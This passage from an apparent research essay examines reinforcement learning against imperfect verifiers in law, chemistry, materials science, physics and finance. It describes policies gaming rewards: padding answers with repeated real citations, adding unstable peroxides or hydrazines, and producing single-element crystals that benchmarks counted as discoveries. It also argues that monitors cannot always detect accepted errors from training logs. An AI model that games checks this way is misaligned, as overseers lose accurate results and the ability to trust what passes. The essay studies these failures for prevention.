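- If two or more do, it reports a conflict.
- If none does and j is true, it returns c.
- If none does and j is false, it reports that there is no answer.

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) interpret a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and a missing answer as a gap. They add that Catala helped to expose a bug in the French family benefits agency's software, which had departed from what the legislature intended. But if nobody wrote down an exception, Catala returns the default conclusion without reporting an error.

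Even when a rule lists every exception, the meaning of the words in its conditions can be unclear. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a general rule has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank displayed as a war memorial. Hart thought judges had to use discretion in such cases, but a programmer has to decide them in advance. If the program defines a vehicle as anything with a motor, it bans electric wheelchairs and allows bicycles, whether or not a court would agree.

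### Training against a legal verifier

Heydari and Leowald propose training language models on this kind of program. The model translates a statute into an extended version of Catala. A small kernel, like Lean's, then checks that each operation suits its data, that every input gives a defined result, and that certain invariants hold. An invariant is a statement that should be true for every input, such as "the tax owed is never negative". The kernel tests each invariant with a solver that searches for a counterexample. Other software runs the translated rules on worked examples from legal commentaries.

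In the basic version of the reward, a translation gets full credit if it passes the kernel's type check and the tests, partial credit if it passes only the type check, and none otherwise. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring translations more likely.

Heydari and Leowald promise provably correct results for settled matters such as deadlines. For uncertain matters, the kernel checks only the structure of an argument. For example, their test of whether Congress may regulate an activity as interstate commerce has five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The kernel checks that an argument covers all five in the right order and without contradiction, but the language model supplies the answer on each factor.

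The article claims that the kernel provides "a perfect reward signal for training" and that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense". It acknowledges that a translation may encode the wrong rule, which it calls the specification gap. It argues that this gap is "strictly smaller" than the problems of unverified systems, which must also interpret the law and can additionally invent sources or miscalculate. The article is a design proposal and reports no training run or benchmark result.

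### Whether the reward can be gamed

The argument assumes that the kernel is sound and deterministic. This is plausible because the kernel is small, the language model cannot influence it, and the solver's methods are sound for the linear arithmetic that many tax and deadline rules need. But determinism also makes any error in the encoded rules systematic.

Training can reward an output that the verifier cannot certify, contrary to what Heydari and Leowald infer, because their reward gives partial credit. Suppose the policy writes four translations. One passes the type check but fails its tests, and the other three fail both. The rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives the first translation an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had been fully correct. A later version of the reward reduces this problem by using the kernel's verdict to set the sign of the reward.

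The conclusion that nobody can game the reward follows only if whatever the verifier certifies is good law. The kernel certifies only that a result follows from the encoded rules, and in this design the policy writes those rules. The mathematical systems that Heydari and Leowald cite as precedents mostly search for proofs of statements they are given. A closer precedent is the policy that Yan and colleagues trained to write program specifications. That policy learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

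To guard against this, Heydari and Leowald would supplement the worked examples by rewarding a translation whose structure matches the statute's sections, and by translating it back into ordinary language to compare with the original. These checks, not the kernel, connect the reward to the law. Comparing the two texts for meaning presumably requires a language model, but Heydari and Leowald elsewhere reject rewards from such judges as noisy and gameable.

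Their reply about the size of the gap is right if it concerns the kinds of error a system can make. A verified system avoids arithmetic slips in the encoded part of the law, and a reviewer can see which rule it applied. But it won't necessarily give fewer wrong answers, because formalizing the law adds a step that can go wrong. Heydari and Leowald cite a study of contract coverage in which language models that wrote their own logical rules without guidance often did worse than models that answered directly. The reply also compares finished systems, whereas during training a misreading that passes the checks earns a reward and becomes more common.

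### A deadline that falls on a Saturday

Deadlines are a good test because they belong to the settled core of law. They also matter to lawyers. Heydari and Leowald cite an Oregon malpractice insurer's figure that missed deadlines account for 28% of claims. Their example applies sections 187 to 193 of the German Civil Code to a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January 2026.

1. Under section 187, the day of the event does not count, so the period starts on 1 February.
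2. Under section 188, the period would end on 31 February. Since that date does not exist, it ends on the last day of the month, Saturday 28 February.
3. Under section 193, given in English in LawEuro's *Division 4. Periods of time and fixed dates*, the next working day replaces a last day that falls on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday. The deadline is therefore Monday 2 March.

A checker that omits section 193, which moves a deadline from a weekend or holiday to the next working day, returns 28 February and rejects the correct, later date. Heydari and Leowald's kernel would verify that the deadline is not before the event or the unextended deadline, but both dates pass these checks. If the last days of periods fall evenly across the week, the checker is wrong about two periods in seven because of weekends, and holidays add more errors.

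One worked example that ends on a weekend would expose the omission. Heydari and Leowald also suggest automatically generating hundreds of thousands of test inputs to explore both branches of every rule. But a rule that nobody encoded has no branches to explore, and a generated input doesn't come with the legally correct answer.

The paper's own summary of section 188 shows how easily a translation can go wrong. It says that a period ends on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger". Read literally, this means that a one-month period triggered by an event on 10 March ends on 9 April, but under the Code it ends on 10 April. The wording is probably just loose, but a program that followed it would still satisfy both invariants, and most of its deadlines would be a day early.

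Adding section 193 to every calculation causes a different error. On 17 February 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the section does not apply to notice periods, either directly or by analogy. For example, if a contract can end only at the end of a month, with at least one month's notice, then notice to end it on 31 March 2026 must arrive by Saturday 28 February. Code that applied section 193 would wrongly accept notice on Monday 2 March.

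| Case | Without section 193 | Always extends | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month period after an event on 31 January | 28 February | 2 March | 2 March |
| Last day for notice to end the contract on 31 March | 28 February | 2 March | 28 February |

Each checker gets one case right and the other wrong. An extension would shorten the other party's warning. An Austrian decision published by JUSLINE relies on this reason, holding that an employee's minimum notice cannot be reduced even slightly.

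If D is the unextended last day, a programmer could encode the German rule as

((( | notice period := D) | D falls on a weekend or holiday := next working day) | true := D).

The innermost exception keeps D for notice periods, and the one around it moves other deadlines. A programmer needs to know the case law to write this correctly, because section 193 doesn't mention notice periods. The parliamentary record could even mislead them. *Schriftlicher Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (Kanka, 1965) reports that the German parliament's legal committee expected the section to cover notice due by a particular working day and left questions about short notice periods to the courts.

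Even "working day" has more than one meaning in German tenancy law. The Federal Court of Justice held in *Kündigung des Wohnraummietvertrages wegen fortlaufend unpünktlichen Mietzahlungen* (2010) that Saturdays do not count towards the three working days that tenants have to pay their rent. *Kommentierung VIII ZR 129 291 09*, a commentary from the German housing association vhw, explains that most rent is now paid through banks, which are mostly closed on Saturdays. Saturdays generally do count towards the three working days allowed for giving notice. In August 2026, which began on a Saturday, rent was therefore due by Wednesday the 5th, but notice had to arrive by Tuesday the 4th. A program with a single definition of "working day" gets one of these dates wrong.

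### Rewarding real citations

Heydari and Leowald would also have the kernel check that a cited case exists and is quoted accurately. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in reinforcement learning. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on Chinese judicial documents, and rewarded it both for its answers and for the share of its statute citations that matched a real provision in name, number and wording.

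In one run, the citation reward stayed on throughout. In another, the software dropped the reward once it stopped improving results on separate cases, then restored the best earlier version of the policy.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Citation reward always on | Citation reward dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that are real | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
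| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Score for applying statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

With the reward always on, the policy cited real statutes repeatedly, which made its false citations a smaller share of the total. A rough calculation suggests that this repetition explains most of the increase in the share of real citations. If the policy had kept its initial 1.5 or so false citations per response and added only real ones until it reached 12.46 citations in total, the share of real citations would have been about 0.88. The rest of the rise to 0.934 probably came from fewer false citations, so the reward did some good. The policy's ability to apply the right statutes barely changed.

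The reward measured whether citations were real, but the designers also wanted them to be relevant and useful. The problem did not come from the database of statutes, so the result doesn't show what a policy would learn from a false legal rule. It is evidence against assuming that a factual check on legal sources is hard to game.

### Averaged incomes in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients using a false rule about income. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that, by law, the benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Nobody trained an AI system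 on the scheme's results, but its calculation checked people's declarations much as a verifier checks outputs.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They correctly declare no income while on benefits. Their earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore yields $1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the tax data and the arithmetic are correct.

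The same calculation gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight. According to *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, an expert study for the official inquiry, averaging assumes that income varies little between fortnights. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that this assumption fails for people without standard full-time hours, especially students. These people are also likely to claim benefits for part of a year, so the scheme applied averaging to a group for whom the assumption often failed.

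Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the figure was accurate, according to passages from the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia republished. Robodebt applied it automatically unless the recipient supplied other information that the department accepted. The formula stayed the same, but the scheme removed a step that had helped limit its use to cases where it was valid.

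The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The government had already decided in 2020 to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

### When legislatures and courts change the rule

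A correct legal checker can become wrong when the law changes. Section 193 originally covered only Sundays and holidays, and the legislature added Saturdays in 1965, according to *Sonnabend* (2020), a German legal note. Kanka attributes the change to the five-day week, which most working people had by then. Under the older text, a deadline on Saturday 28 February would have stayed on that day. A checker written in 1964 to apply that text would have been wrong about Saturdays after the amendment.

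Courts change the law too, and Heydari and Leowald expect this to help verification. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats precedents as rankings of reasons. If a court bans mopeds from the park because they are dangerously fast, even though people ride them for fun, it ranks danger above recreation, and a later court must also ban an equally dangerous motorized scooter. A case about an ambulance would involve a reason that no court has yet weighed, so the next court would be free to decide. Heydari and Leowald argue that as rulings accumulate, fewer cases remain open and a verifier can check more of the law.

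The case they cite in support, *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, also illustrates the main difficulty. The question was whether a dredge counts as a vessel. A US appeals court held that it did not, because the court had already ruled that a comparable construction platform was not a vessel. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the dredge was a vessel.

A verifier that encoded the earlier ruling would have rewarded "not a vessel" and rejected the answer that the Supreme Court gave in 2005. Lawyers could disagree about whether the verifier's verdicts were wrong before then, since one can view the Court as correcting a mistake or as changing the law. After 2005 they were wrong on either view. A legal verifier therefore needs to encode which court's law applies and on what date.

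Once engineers notice that the law has changed, they can update the encoded rule in an afternoon. But a policy trained on the old verdicts would still tend to answer "not a vessel" and would need further training against the new rule.

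## Scientific models used as reward

Verifiers in chemistry and physics go wrong because their calculations are approximate, not because the facts change, as they do when a legislature changes a legal deadline. Scientists can rarely solve the exact equations for a system of practical interest, so they use approximations. An approximation that works for one class of molecules may fail for another, and training can shift a policy's outputs from the first class to the second.

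### Why scientists train on computed scores

Reinforcement learning needs to score far more candidates than a laboratory can test. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a program that proposes crystals. It produced 64 candidates in each of 750 rounds, and the total of 48,000 was far too many to make and measure. *BoKDiff* (2025), a method for generating drug molecules, relies on computed scores because testing its new molecules by experiment was infeasible.

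| Reward | What the software calculates | What has to be true for the reward to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Docking score | How well a molecule fits into a pocket of a protein | The protein keeps roughly the shape on file, and a simple energy formula reflects real binding |
| Quantum-chemistry energy | The energy of a material's electrons, usually with density functional theory (DFT) | DFT's approximations suit this kind of material |
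| Learned interatomic potential | A neural network's prediction of that energy | The material resembles the network's training data |
| Structure-prediction confidence | A network's estimate of how accurately it has placed a molecule in a protein | Molecules that the network places confidently are ones that bind |
| Equation residual | How far an output is from satisfying an equation | The equation contains every effect that matters |

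Even a single docking score depends on several assumptions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how software scores molecules against a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The software adjusts the molecule's hydrogen atoms to match the body's acidity, builds a three-dimensional shape and relaxes it using a simple formula for the forces between atoms. It then searches for the best fit inside a cube two nanometres wide, centred on where a known molecule binds. If a new molecule binds outside the cube, its score is for the wrong site.

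Even docking can be too slow. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates* (2026) scores tens of thousands of molecules per round, so it uses neural networks that predict a docking program's scores. *CrystalGym* (2025) runs DFT during training and treats the results as the most accurate values available, though it acknowledges that better methods exist. It also keeps each crystal's basic structure fixed, because letting the atoms settle would take many more calculations.

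These substitutes can make a word like "hit" misleading. *PMO-Dock* (2026), by Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, is a benchmark for programs that optimize docking scores. It counts a molecule as a hit if its docking score passes a threshold and the molecule meets limits on drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. By that definition, a reinforcement learning method called Saturn produced hits in 46% and 65% of its attempts on two proteins held back for the final test. Those percentages are predictions, since a molecule can count as a hit without being made.

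### Weighting a wrong equation

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns a quantity such as temperature or flow by minimizing its disagreement with measurements plus a penalty for violating an equation meant to describe the physics. A wrong equation distorts the result much as a wrong verifier would, although PINN training follows the gradient of this sum directly and involves no accept or reject verdicts.

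Suppose the network has to output a single number u, the fall time of the light ball, and minimizes

(u − data)² + k(u − model)²,

where k is the weight of the physics penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = (data + k · model)/(1 + k).

When the measured time is 3.60 seconds and the vacuum time is 3.03, increasing the strength of the physics penalty from k = 1 to k = 9 moves the network's prediction from about 3.32 seconds to 3.09, further from the measured time.

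If the measurement is exact, any positive weight does harm here. With a noisy measurement, a wrong model can still help. Let σ be the standard deviation of the stopwatch's error and δ the model's error. The average squared error of u is then

(σ² + k²δ²)/(1 + k)²,

which is smallest at k = σ²/δ². For a stopwatch error of 0.2 seconds, the best weight is about 0.12 for the light ball and about 80 for the dense one, because the vacuum formula is off by only 0.022 seconds for the dense ball. A developer who chooses one weight for both balls will trust the formula too much for one or too little for the other.

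The training loss may not reveal that the equation is wrong. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained PINNs with a wrong coefficient and no measurements, so the training signal came only from the equation and its boundary conditions. For fluid in a square box with a sliding lid, coefficients that were off by 5 to 100% produced solutions that differed by 26 to 71% from the solution of a network trained with the right coefficient. The losses were between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the right coefficient. Imperfect training probably accounts for part of the difference in solutions, since even networks with the right coefficient were 10 to 63% away from published reference values.

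A wrong coefficient can lower the loss. In one comparison, a network trained with a viscosity that was a third too small had a loss of 0.00626 partway through training, while a network trained with the correct viscosity had a loss of 0.00750. The smaller viscosity shrinks one term of the residual regardless of how well the network has learned. After further optimization, the loss was 0.00058 with the wrong viscosity and 0.00025 with the correct one.

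McShannon and Dietrich also found a way to recover the coefficient from the finished network. If the residual has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, the best estimate of ν is

(A · B)/(B · B).

For a ball falling in a vacuum, A is the acceleration in the network's solution, B is 1 and ν is g, so the formula returns the average acceleration. If someone had typed 8.91 instead of 9.81 for g, the result would be close to 8.91. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of a shock wave, the method flagged every network whose coefficient was off by 2% or more, and only 3 of 300 correct ones. But it only compares the network with its documentation, so if an engineer leaves out drag and documents the vacuum equation, the method returns 9.81 and does not flag the network.

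### Learning the missing term

Engineers can also let a network learn what the equation leaves out. Zou, Meng and Karniadakis (2023) added neural networks to a PINN to correct an imperfect equation. In the single-number example, the penalty becomes

k(u − model − s)²,

where s is the learned discrepancy. With s = 0.57 and u = 3.60, both parts of the loss are zero for any k, so the vacuum formula no longer pulls the answer away from the measurement.

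A correction with a single free number would absorb a stopwatch error just as easily. The correction becomes useful when it is a function that many measurements share, such as the deceleration from drag at each speed. Drops of up to 12 metres would show how drag affects the light ball at speeds up to about 13 m/s. The ball reaches 18.9 m/s in a 45-metre drop, so predicting that drop would require extrapolation.

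Zou and colleagues tested their method on flows of non-Newtonian fluids, whose viscosity depends on how fast they flow. The added networks reduced the gap between the equations and the observations. *Deep learning for model correction of dynamical systems with data scarcity* (2024) describes a similar correction for models that step a system forward in time. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) extends the idea to neural operators, networks that learn to solve a whole family of equations. Its imperfect starting point can be a numerical solver or another trained network.

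Such corrections address a weakness in the earlier evidence for PINNs. According to *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks*, most demonstrations used problems in which some solution fits both the equation and the data. The light ball has no such solution. Raissi, Perdikaris and colleagues (2024) consider partly known physics the most interesting case for applications, and describe inferring the missing terms from scattered measurements.

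All these methods need measurements of the real system, and developers often train on computed rewards because they don't have any. A correction learned from a few measured molecules may therefore do little to fix the reward for the unfamiliar ones that a policy proposes.

### Molecules that passed the check

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), citing a 2019 study by Renz and colleagues, warn in *MolecularIQ* that verifiers based on predictive models of chemistry can be biased and that optimizers can exploit them, so a higher score need not mean a better answer. Their benchmark asks only questions that a program can answer exactly from a molecule's structure, such as how many rings the molecule has. This avoids the errors of a predictive model but leaves out properties such as solubility, which the program cannot determine exactly.

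*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the training of ether0, a language model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 chemistry questions. When a task required a molecule with a given formula, ether0 sometimes added peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms and are often unstable, to reach the right number of oxygens. When a task required a more soluble version of a molecule, with solubility predicted by a neural network, it added hydrazines, which are reactive groups with two linked nitrogen atoms. Hand-written rules, predictive models and a standard drug-likeness score all failed to prevent such tricks.

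The peroxides were possible because the specification was weak. The program counted the oxygen atoms correctly, but nothing required the molecule to be sensible. The hydrazines are harder to classify, because the solubility network may have overestimated their solubility or may have been right about the solubility of molecules that no chemist would want. Narayanan and colleagues' account of the exploit doesn't settle this because it includes no measured solubilities.

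To fix this, they collected the rings and small fragments found in molecules that chemists had made, and rejected any answer containing a ring or fragment outside that collection. They describe this as relatively conservative. It also creates false negatives, because it rejects workable molecules that contain a new ring.

Nitro groups passed the filter because they are common in real molecules, and the policy overused them. Narayanan and colleagues removed many answers with nitro groups or other unwanted features from the examples they used to combine their specialist models. In the last 50 of the 434 steps of final training, they also gave a bonus for correct answers without those features.

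Another of ether0's verifiers seems to have been weaker than ether0 on a closely related task. To check a proposed synthesis, the software used a model, the Molecular Transformer, to predict the reaction's product. On held-out reactions, that model predicted the right product 64.1% of the time, compared with 70% for ether0. This suggests that some of the verifier's rejections were mistakes by the Molecular Transformer, although its accuracy in training may have differed because the synthesis tasks used different reactions.

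For properties that no program predicts accurately, such as scent and toxicity, the team wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers came from measurements. This removes the predictive model from the reward but limits the questions to molecules that somebody has already tested.

Docking scores have a related weakness, since a molecule can score well and still make a poor drug. In *Pharmacophore-Guided Generative Design of Novel Drug-Like Molecules* (2025), a baseline set of generated molecules had a favourable average docking score of −8.65, but its averages were 0.30 for drug-likeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 6.28 for difficulty of synthesis, on a scale from 1 to 10. To count as a hit in *PMO-Dock*, a molecule needs a drug-likeness of at least 0.5 and a difficulty of synthesis of at most 5. A molecule with the baseline's average values would fail both requirements.

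### Crystals that only looked new

Prakash and colleagues give the most detailed account of a policy exploiting a scientific reward. They rewarded their crystal generator for proposing new, stable materials. A crystal is stable if no combination of other materials made from the same elements has a lower energy. The reward therefore depended on energies from a learned potential called UMA and on a list of known competing materials. The policy exploited one version of the reward after another.

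1. At first, the reward had no upper limit. The policy moved to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds, because UMA placed them unrealistically far below their few known competitors.
2. The researchers capped the reward. The policy moved to combinations of elements with few known competitors, where almost anything looks stable.
3. They excluded crystals with fewer than 12 close competitors from the update. The share of such crystals rose from 19% to 58%. Nearly all of the growth came from single elements in unusual arrangements, such as magnesium atoms packed in a different pattern from ordinary magnesium.
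4. They gave every single-element crystal a fixed penalty, and the policy stopped producing them in quantity.

The third version shows that leaving outputs unjudged can encourage a model to produce them. Excluded crystals had an advantage of zero, but GRPO made the below-average crystals in the rest of the group less likely, so the excluded ones could gain probability without earning a reward.

The public benchmark LeMat-GenBench counted the rearranged elements as discoveries because it counts crystals that are nearly stable, differ from the others in the batch and match none of about 5.3 million known structures. The last two rows of the table are calculated from shares that Prakash and colleagues report.

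| Share of 2,500 generated crystals | Before reinforcement learning | Without the single-element penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as discoveries | 13.4% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Discoveries with more than one element | 13.2% | 17.5% | 45.4% |
| Discoveries with at least 12 close competitors | 10.5% | 13.8% | 34.8% |

Without the penalty, the benchmark score nearly tripled, but the share of well-supported discoveries rose by only about 3 percentage points. With the penalty, that share more than tripled. The real gain from training against the same learned potential can therefore be small or substantial, depending on the rest of the reward.

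Prakash and colleagues checked a sample of the claims with DFT, which no version of the reward had used. DFT matched UMA's result for 63 of 67 crystals with enough known competitors. For 21 crystals with too few, DFT gave similar energies but could not determine whether they were stable, because its list of competitors had the same gaps. Learned potentials generally train on DFT results, so this check could miss an error in DFT itself. DFT is also a calculation, so only laboratory experiments could show that the crystals exist.

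### Profits that exist only in the model

In one case from finance, the rules are right but the simulated world is wrong. An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. The option's price implies how much traders expect the asset's price to move, which is called implied volatility. Plotting implied volatility against the set price and the date gives a surface. Some surfaces are impossible in an ideal market because they would allow arbitrage, which is profit without risk.

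Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, built a synthetic market that never allows arbitrage. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied weak programming tests.) Zhang trained a neural network to imitate the market without enforcing the no-arbitrage rules, so some of the surfaces it predicted broke them. Zhang then trained trading policies only inside the network, and penalized some of them in proportion to a surface's distance from the nearest permitted one.

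Zhang splits the reward into the part that a policy would earn in a market that obeys the rules and a remainder called ghost arbitrage, which exists only because of the network's errors. Suppose the network sets a price of $10 for a six-month option to buy a share and $9 for an otherwise identical one-year option. If the share pays no dividend, the longer option should never be cheaper. A policy can make a riskless dollar by selling the six-month option and buying the one-year option, but the real market would never offer those prices.

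On average, the policies trained with the rules as a penalty or as a selection criterion made no profit or lost money at each step, and market shocks made their rule violations much worse. A strategy that never traded earned 0.0191 per step and coped with the shocks almost perfectly.

This is weaker evidence for ghost arbitrage than it first appears, because a policy that had successfully exploited the network's errors should have made money inside the network. These policies could also have matched the baseline by doing nothing, so at least part of their failure was probably poor optimization. A strategy that holds no position would normally earn nothing, which suggests that the testbed's profit calculation favours such a strategy.

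The no-free-lunch theorem has a similar limitation. It assumes that a set of simple, rule-abiding strategies comes close to the best reward available without ghost arbitrage. Under that assumption and some others, unconstrained reinforcement learning can't beat those strategies on profit and on every measure of rule-following at once, unless it behaves like one of them. The theorem depends heavily on the first assumption, which may not hold in a market where good trading is complicated. Zhang proves the results for a finite grid of prices and a particular class of algorithms. The synthetic market also excludes trading costs and outdated prices, which can make real option quotes break the no-arbitrage conditions.

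Zhang's practical conclusion is that a penalty alone does not guarantee compliance. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, similarly warns that the system may ignore a constraint if breaking it raises the total score, and recommends a much larger penalty. This advice is sensible when the constraint is true, but if the constraint comes from a wrong equation, a larger penalty makes the answer worse, as it does for the light ball.

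### When ranking is good enough

Researchers who use these rewards can reply that even an inaccurate score is useful if it ranks candidates well enough for a laboratory to test a promising few, since the tests will catch the errors. Drug discovery provides good evidence for this. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* describes how Lyu and colleagues docked 170 million molecules against two proteins, the bacterial enzyme AmpC and the dopamine D4 receptor. Chemists then made and tested 44 candidates for AmpC and 549 for the D4 receptor, and found some of the most potent molecules known for each.

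Researchers later tested 1,293 high-ranking molecules on AmpC and found that 247 of them, or 19%, were real inhibitors. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared three scores on these molecules. Given one real inhibitor and one inactive molecule, guessing would rank the inhibitor higher 50% of the time. Docking did so 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2, a neural network that predicts binding strength, and 60.5% for the confidence score of the structure predictor AlphaFold 3.

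AlphaFold 3's confidence was almost no help in telling active molecules from inactive ones at the D4 receptor. It averaged 65.4 for 205 active molecules and 66.2 for 336 inactive ones, according to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, an earlier version of the study. A policy rewarded for this confidence could raise its reward considerably without proposing any more molecules that bind.

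The case for ranking candidates by a score is strongest when someone has compared that score with measurements on similar candidates. Lyu and colleagues' molecules all came from 130 known reactions, and docking could only choose among them. Chemists also add knowledge that the score lacks. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* notes that AmpC inhibitors almost always carry a negative charge, so recent screens considered only negatively charged molecules for synthesis. A policy trained on the docking score can instead alter its molecules until the score rises, so the 76.5% may not apply to the molecules it produces.

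Staying close to familiar candidates makes it harder to find new materials, an effect Prakash and colleagues measured. They took 47,795 crystals from the generator before reinforcement learning, when it had been trained only on a database of known materials, and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. Nearly two thirds of the valid ones were close to stable, but only 11.5% were new. Picking the best of so many also favours crystals whose stability is overestimated, the same optimization bias seen with simulators, but the main problem here was that most of the selected crystals were already known.

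Researchers also have to use experimental results to change the reward, or at least to stop using the policy where it fails. If a laboratory rejects one foam ball but the verifier still uses the vacuum formula, the policy will propose another foam ball. Laboratory tests can expose false positives among the chosen candidates, but they will miss good molecules that the score ranks near the bottom unless researchers deliberately test some low-scoring candidates too.

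## Why training data cannot expose the verifier's errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the data from a training run can guarantee finding the verifier's errors unless someone adds information about which outputs are right. This holds even if the data includes every output, verdict and gradient and many saved versions of the policy. Without that added information, engineers can't rely on a pattern such as a sudden jump in reward to reveal that the verifier is wrong.

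### Two programs and half a cent

Suppose a policy writes programs that calculate a tax to the nearest cent. The verifier's rules don't specify how to round exactly half a cent. Program A rounds 12.5 cents up to 13, program B rounds it down to 12, and their results are otherwise the same. The verifier accepts both, but whether each is correct depends on the tax law.

| | Program A (13 cents) | Program B (12 cents) |
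|---|---|---|
| Verifier's verdict | Accept | Accept |
| If the law rounds half a cent up | Right | Wrong |
| If the law rounds half a cent down | Wrong | Right |
| If the law allows either | Right | Right |

Now suppose the policy writes program A twice, program B once and one program that crashes. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives each accepted program an advantage of +0.58 and the crashing one −1.73. These advantages depend only on the verdicts, so they are the same whatever the law is, and so are the update and the next version of the policy. With the same random numbers, that version writes the same programs, which get the same verdicts. The same argument applies to every later step, so the complete logs of the run would be identical under all three laws.

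### Three limits

Moya and colleagues call the training record L_t. It holds all prompts, outputs and verdicts up to time t, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities, gradients and anything that can be calculated from them. They include this much so that nobody can blame the record's limits on poor logging. The verdicts are the only information about correctness in the record.

The assumption for now is that the verifier accepts every right output. A possible assignment of true rewards, c, is then compatible with the verifier if c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) for every task and output. This means that every rejected output is wrong, but an accepted output may be right or wrong.

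Suppose the policy sometimes produces accepted errors under a compatible assignment c₁. The record has the same probability distribution under c₁ as it would if every accepted output were right (c = R). A monitor that uses only this record and raises an alarm in 90% of runs with accepted errors will therefore also raise one in 90% of runs without any.

**Identification.** Knowing that errors exist does not reveal which outputs are wrong. For any c₁ with both right outputs and accepted errors, Moya and colleagues define

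c₂ = R − c₁,

which swaps the labels of all accepted outputs, as the first two laws do for programs A and B. Both assignments include errors and both produce the same record. A monitor that labels program A as right is correct under one and mistaken under the other. Its two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

Engineers might not need to identify the errors if they could make them rarer without also making right outputs rarer. Moya and colleagues call this selective control. No method that uses only the record can guarantee it under every compatible assignment. For example, an update that makes program B rarer reduces errors if the law rounds up, but reduces right answers if it rounds down.

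The third limit also applies to common ways of restraining training. A KL penalty limits how far the probability of errors the verifier accepts can move from its value under the reference policy. If the divergence is 0.02, for example, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. But the penalty limits decreases as well as increases, so it can also hold back an improvement.

Moya and colleagues tested another penalty, which discourages steep reward gradients, on a policy that chose among fixed outputs. Without the penalty, training achieved selective control at none of the recorded times under one labelling and at all of them under the swapped labelling. With the strongest penalty, it did so at less than a quarter of the recorded times under the first labelling and at none under the second. The penalty reversed which labelling did better, and the researchers could not determine from the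 record which labelling was true.

### What the proof assumes

Moya and colleagues keep the verifier unchanged throughout training. If engineers add a rule about half cents midway, the new verdicts can distinguish program A from program B, but the information comes from whoever looked up the law. A change that uses no such information doesn't help. For example, engineers could shorten the time steps of a simulator that leaves out drag, but its verdicts still wouldn't depend on whether the real world contains air.

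The assumption of **no false negatives** matters most here, because a verifier with a wrong model often rejects true answers. Dropping it does not weaken the limits, because the larger set of compatible assignments still contains the pairs that the proofs use. The falling-ball verifier provides a new kind of pair. The right answer for the light ball is 3.03 seconds in a world without air and 3.60 seconds in the real world. The verifier accepts 3.03 and rejects 3.60 in both, so nobody can tell from the record that it is rejecting the truth.

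False negatives also make control harder. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, p_H the probability of an accepted error, and m the probability of a right output that the verifier rejects. The total probability of a right output is then

p_G = p − p_H + m.

If the verifier never rejects right outputs, reducing accepted errors while holding the acceptance rate steady must produce more right outputs. But if it rejects some, and the share it rejects can change, right outputs may become rarer overall, because the policy may lose more of the rejected ones than it gains in accepted ones.

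Someone who knows the tax law can rule out two of the three rows in the table. Moya and colleagues state that their argument no longer applies once such outside knowledge excludes the assignments used in the proof. Even then, one still has to show that the available updates reduce errors.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that a monitor will work under every assignment compatible with the record, but they do not imply that every monitor fails on every task. A monitor that flags unusually short programs may work well where the errors happen to be short. Many compatible assignments are also absurd, such as one under which a correct sorting program counts as wrong on Tuesdays, so the theorems are a poor forecast of how often monitors fail. The absurdity objection is weaker when the verifier's model of the domain may be wrong, because the verifier's designers believe in one of the two worlds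 and so cannot dismiss it as absurd. If the other world is also plausible, they cannot tell from the record which is real.

### How people spot exploits anyway

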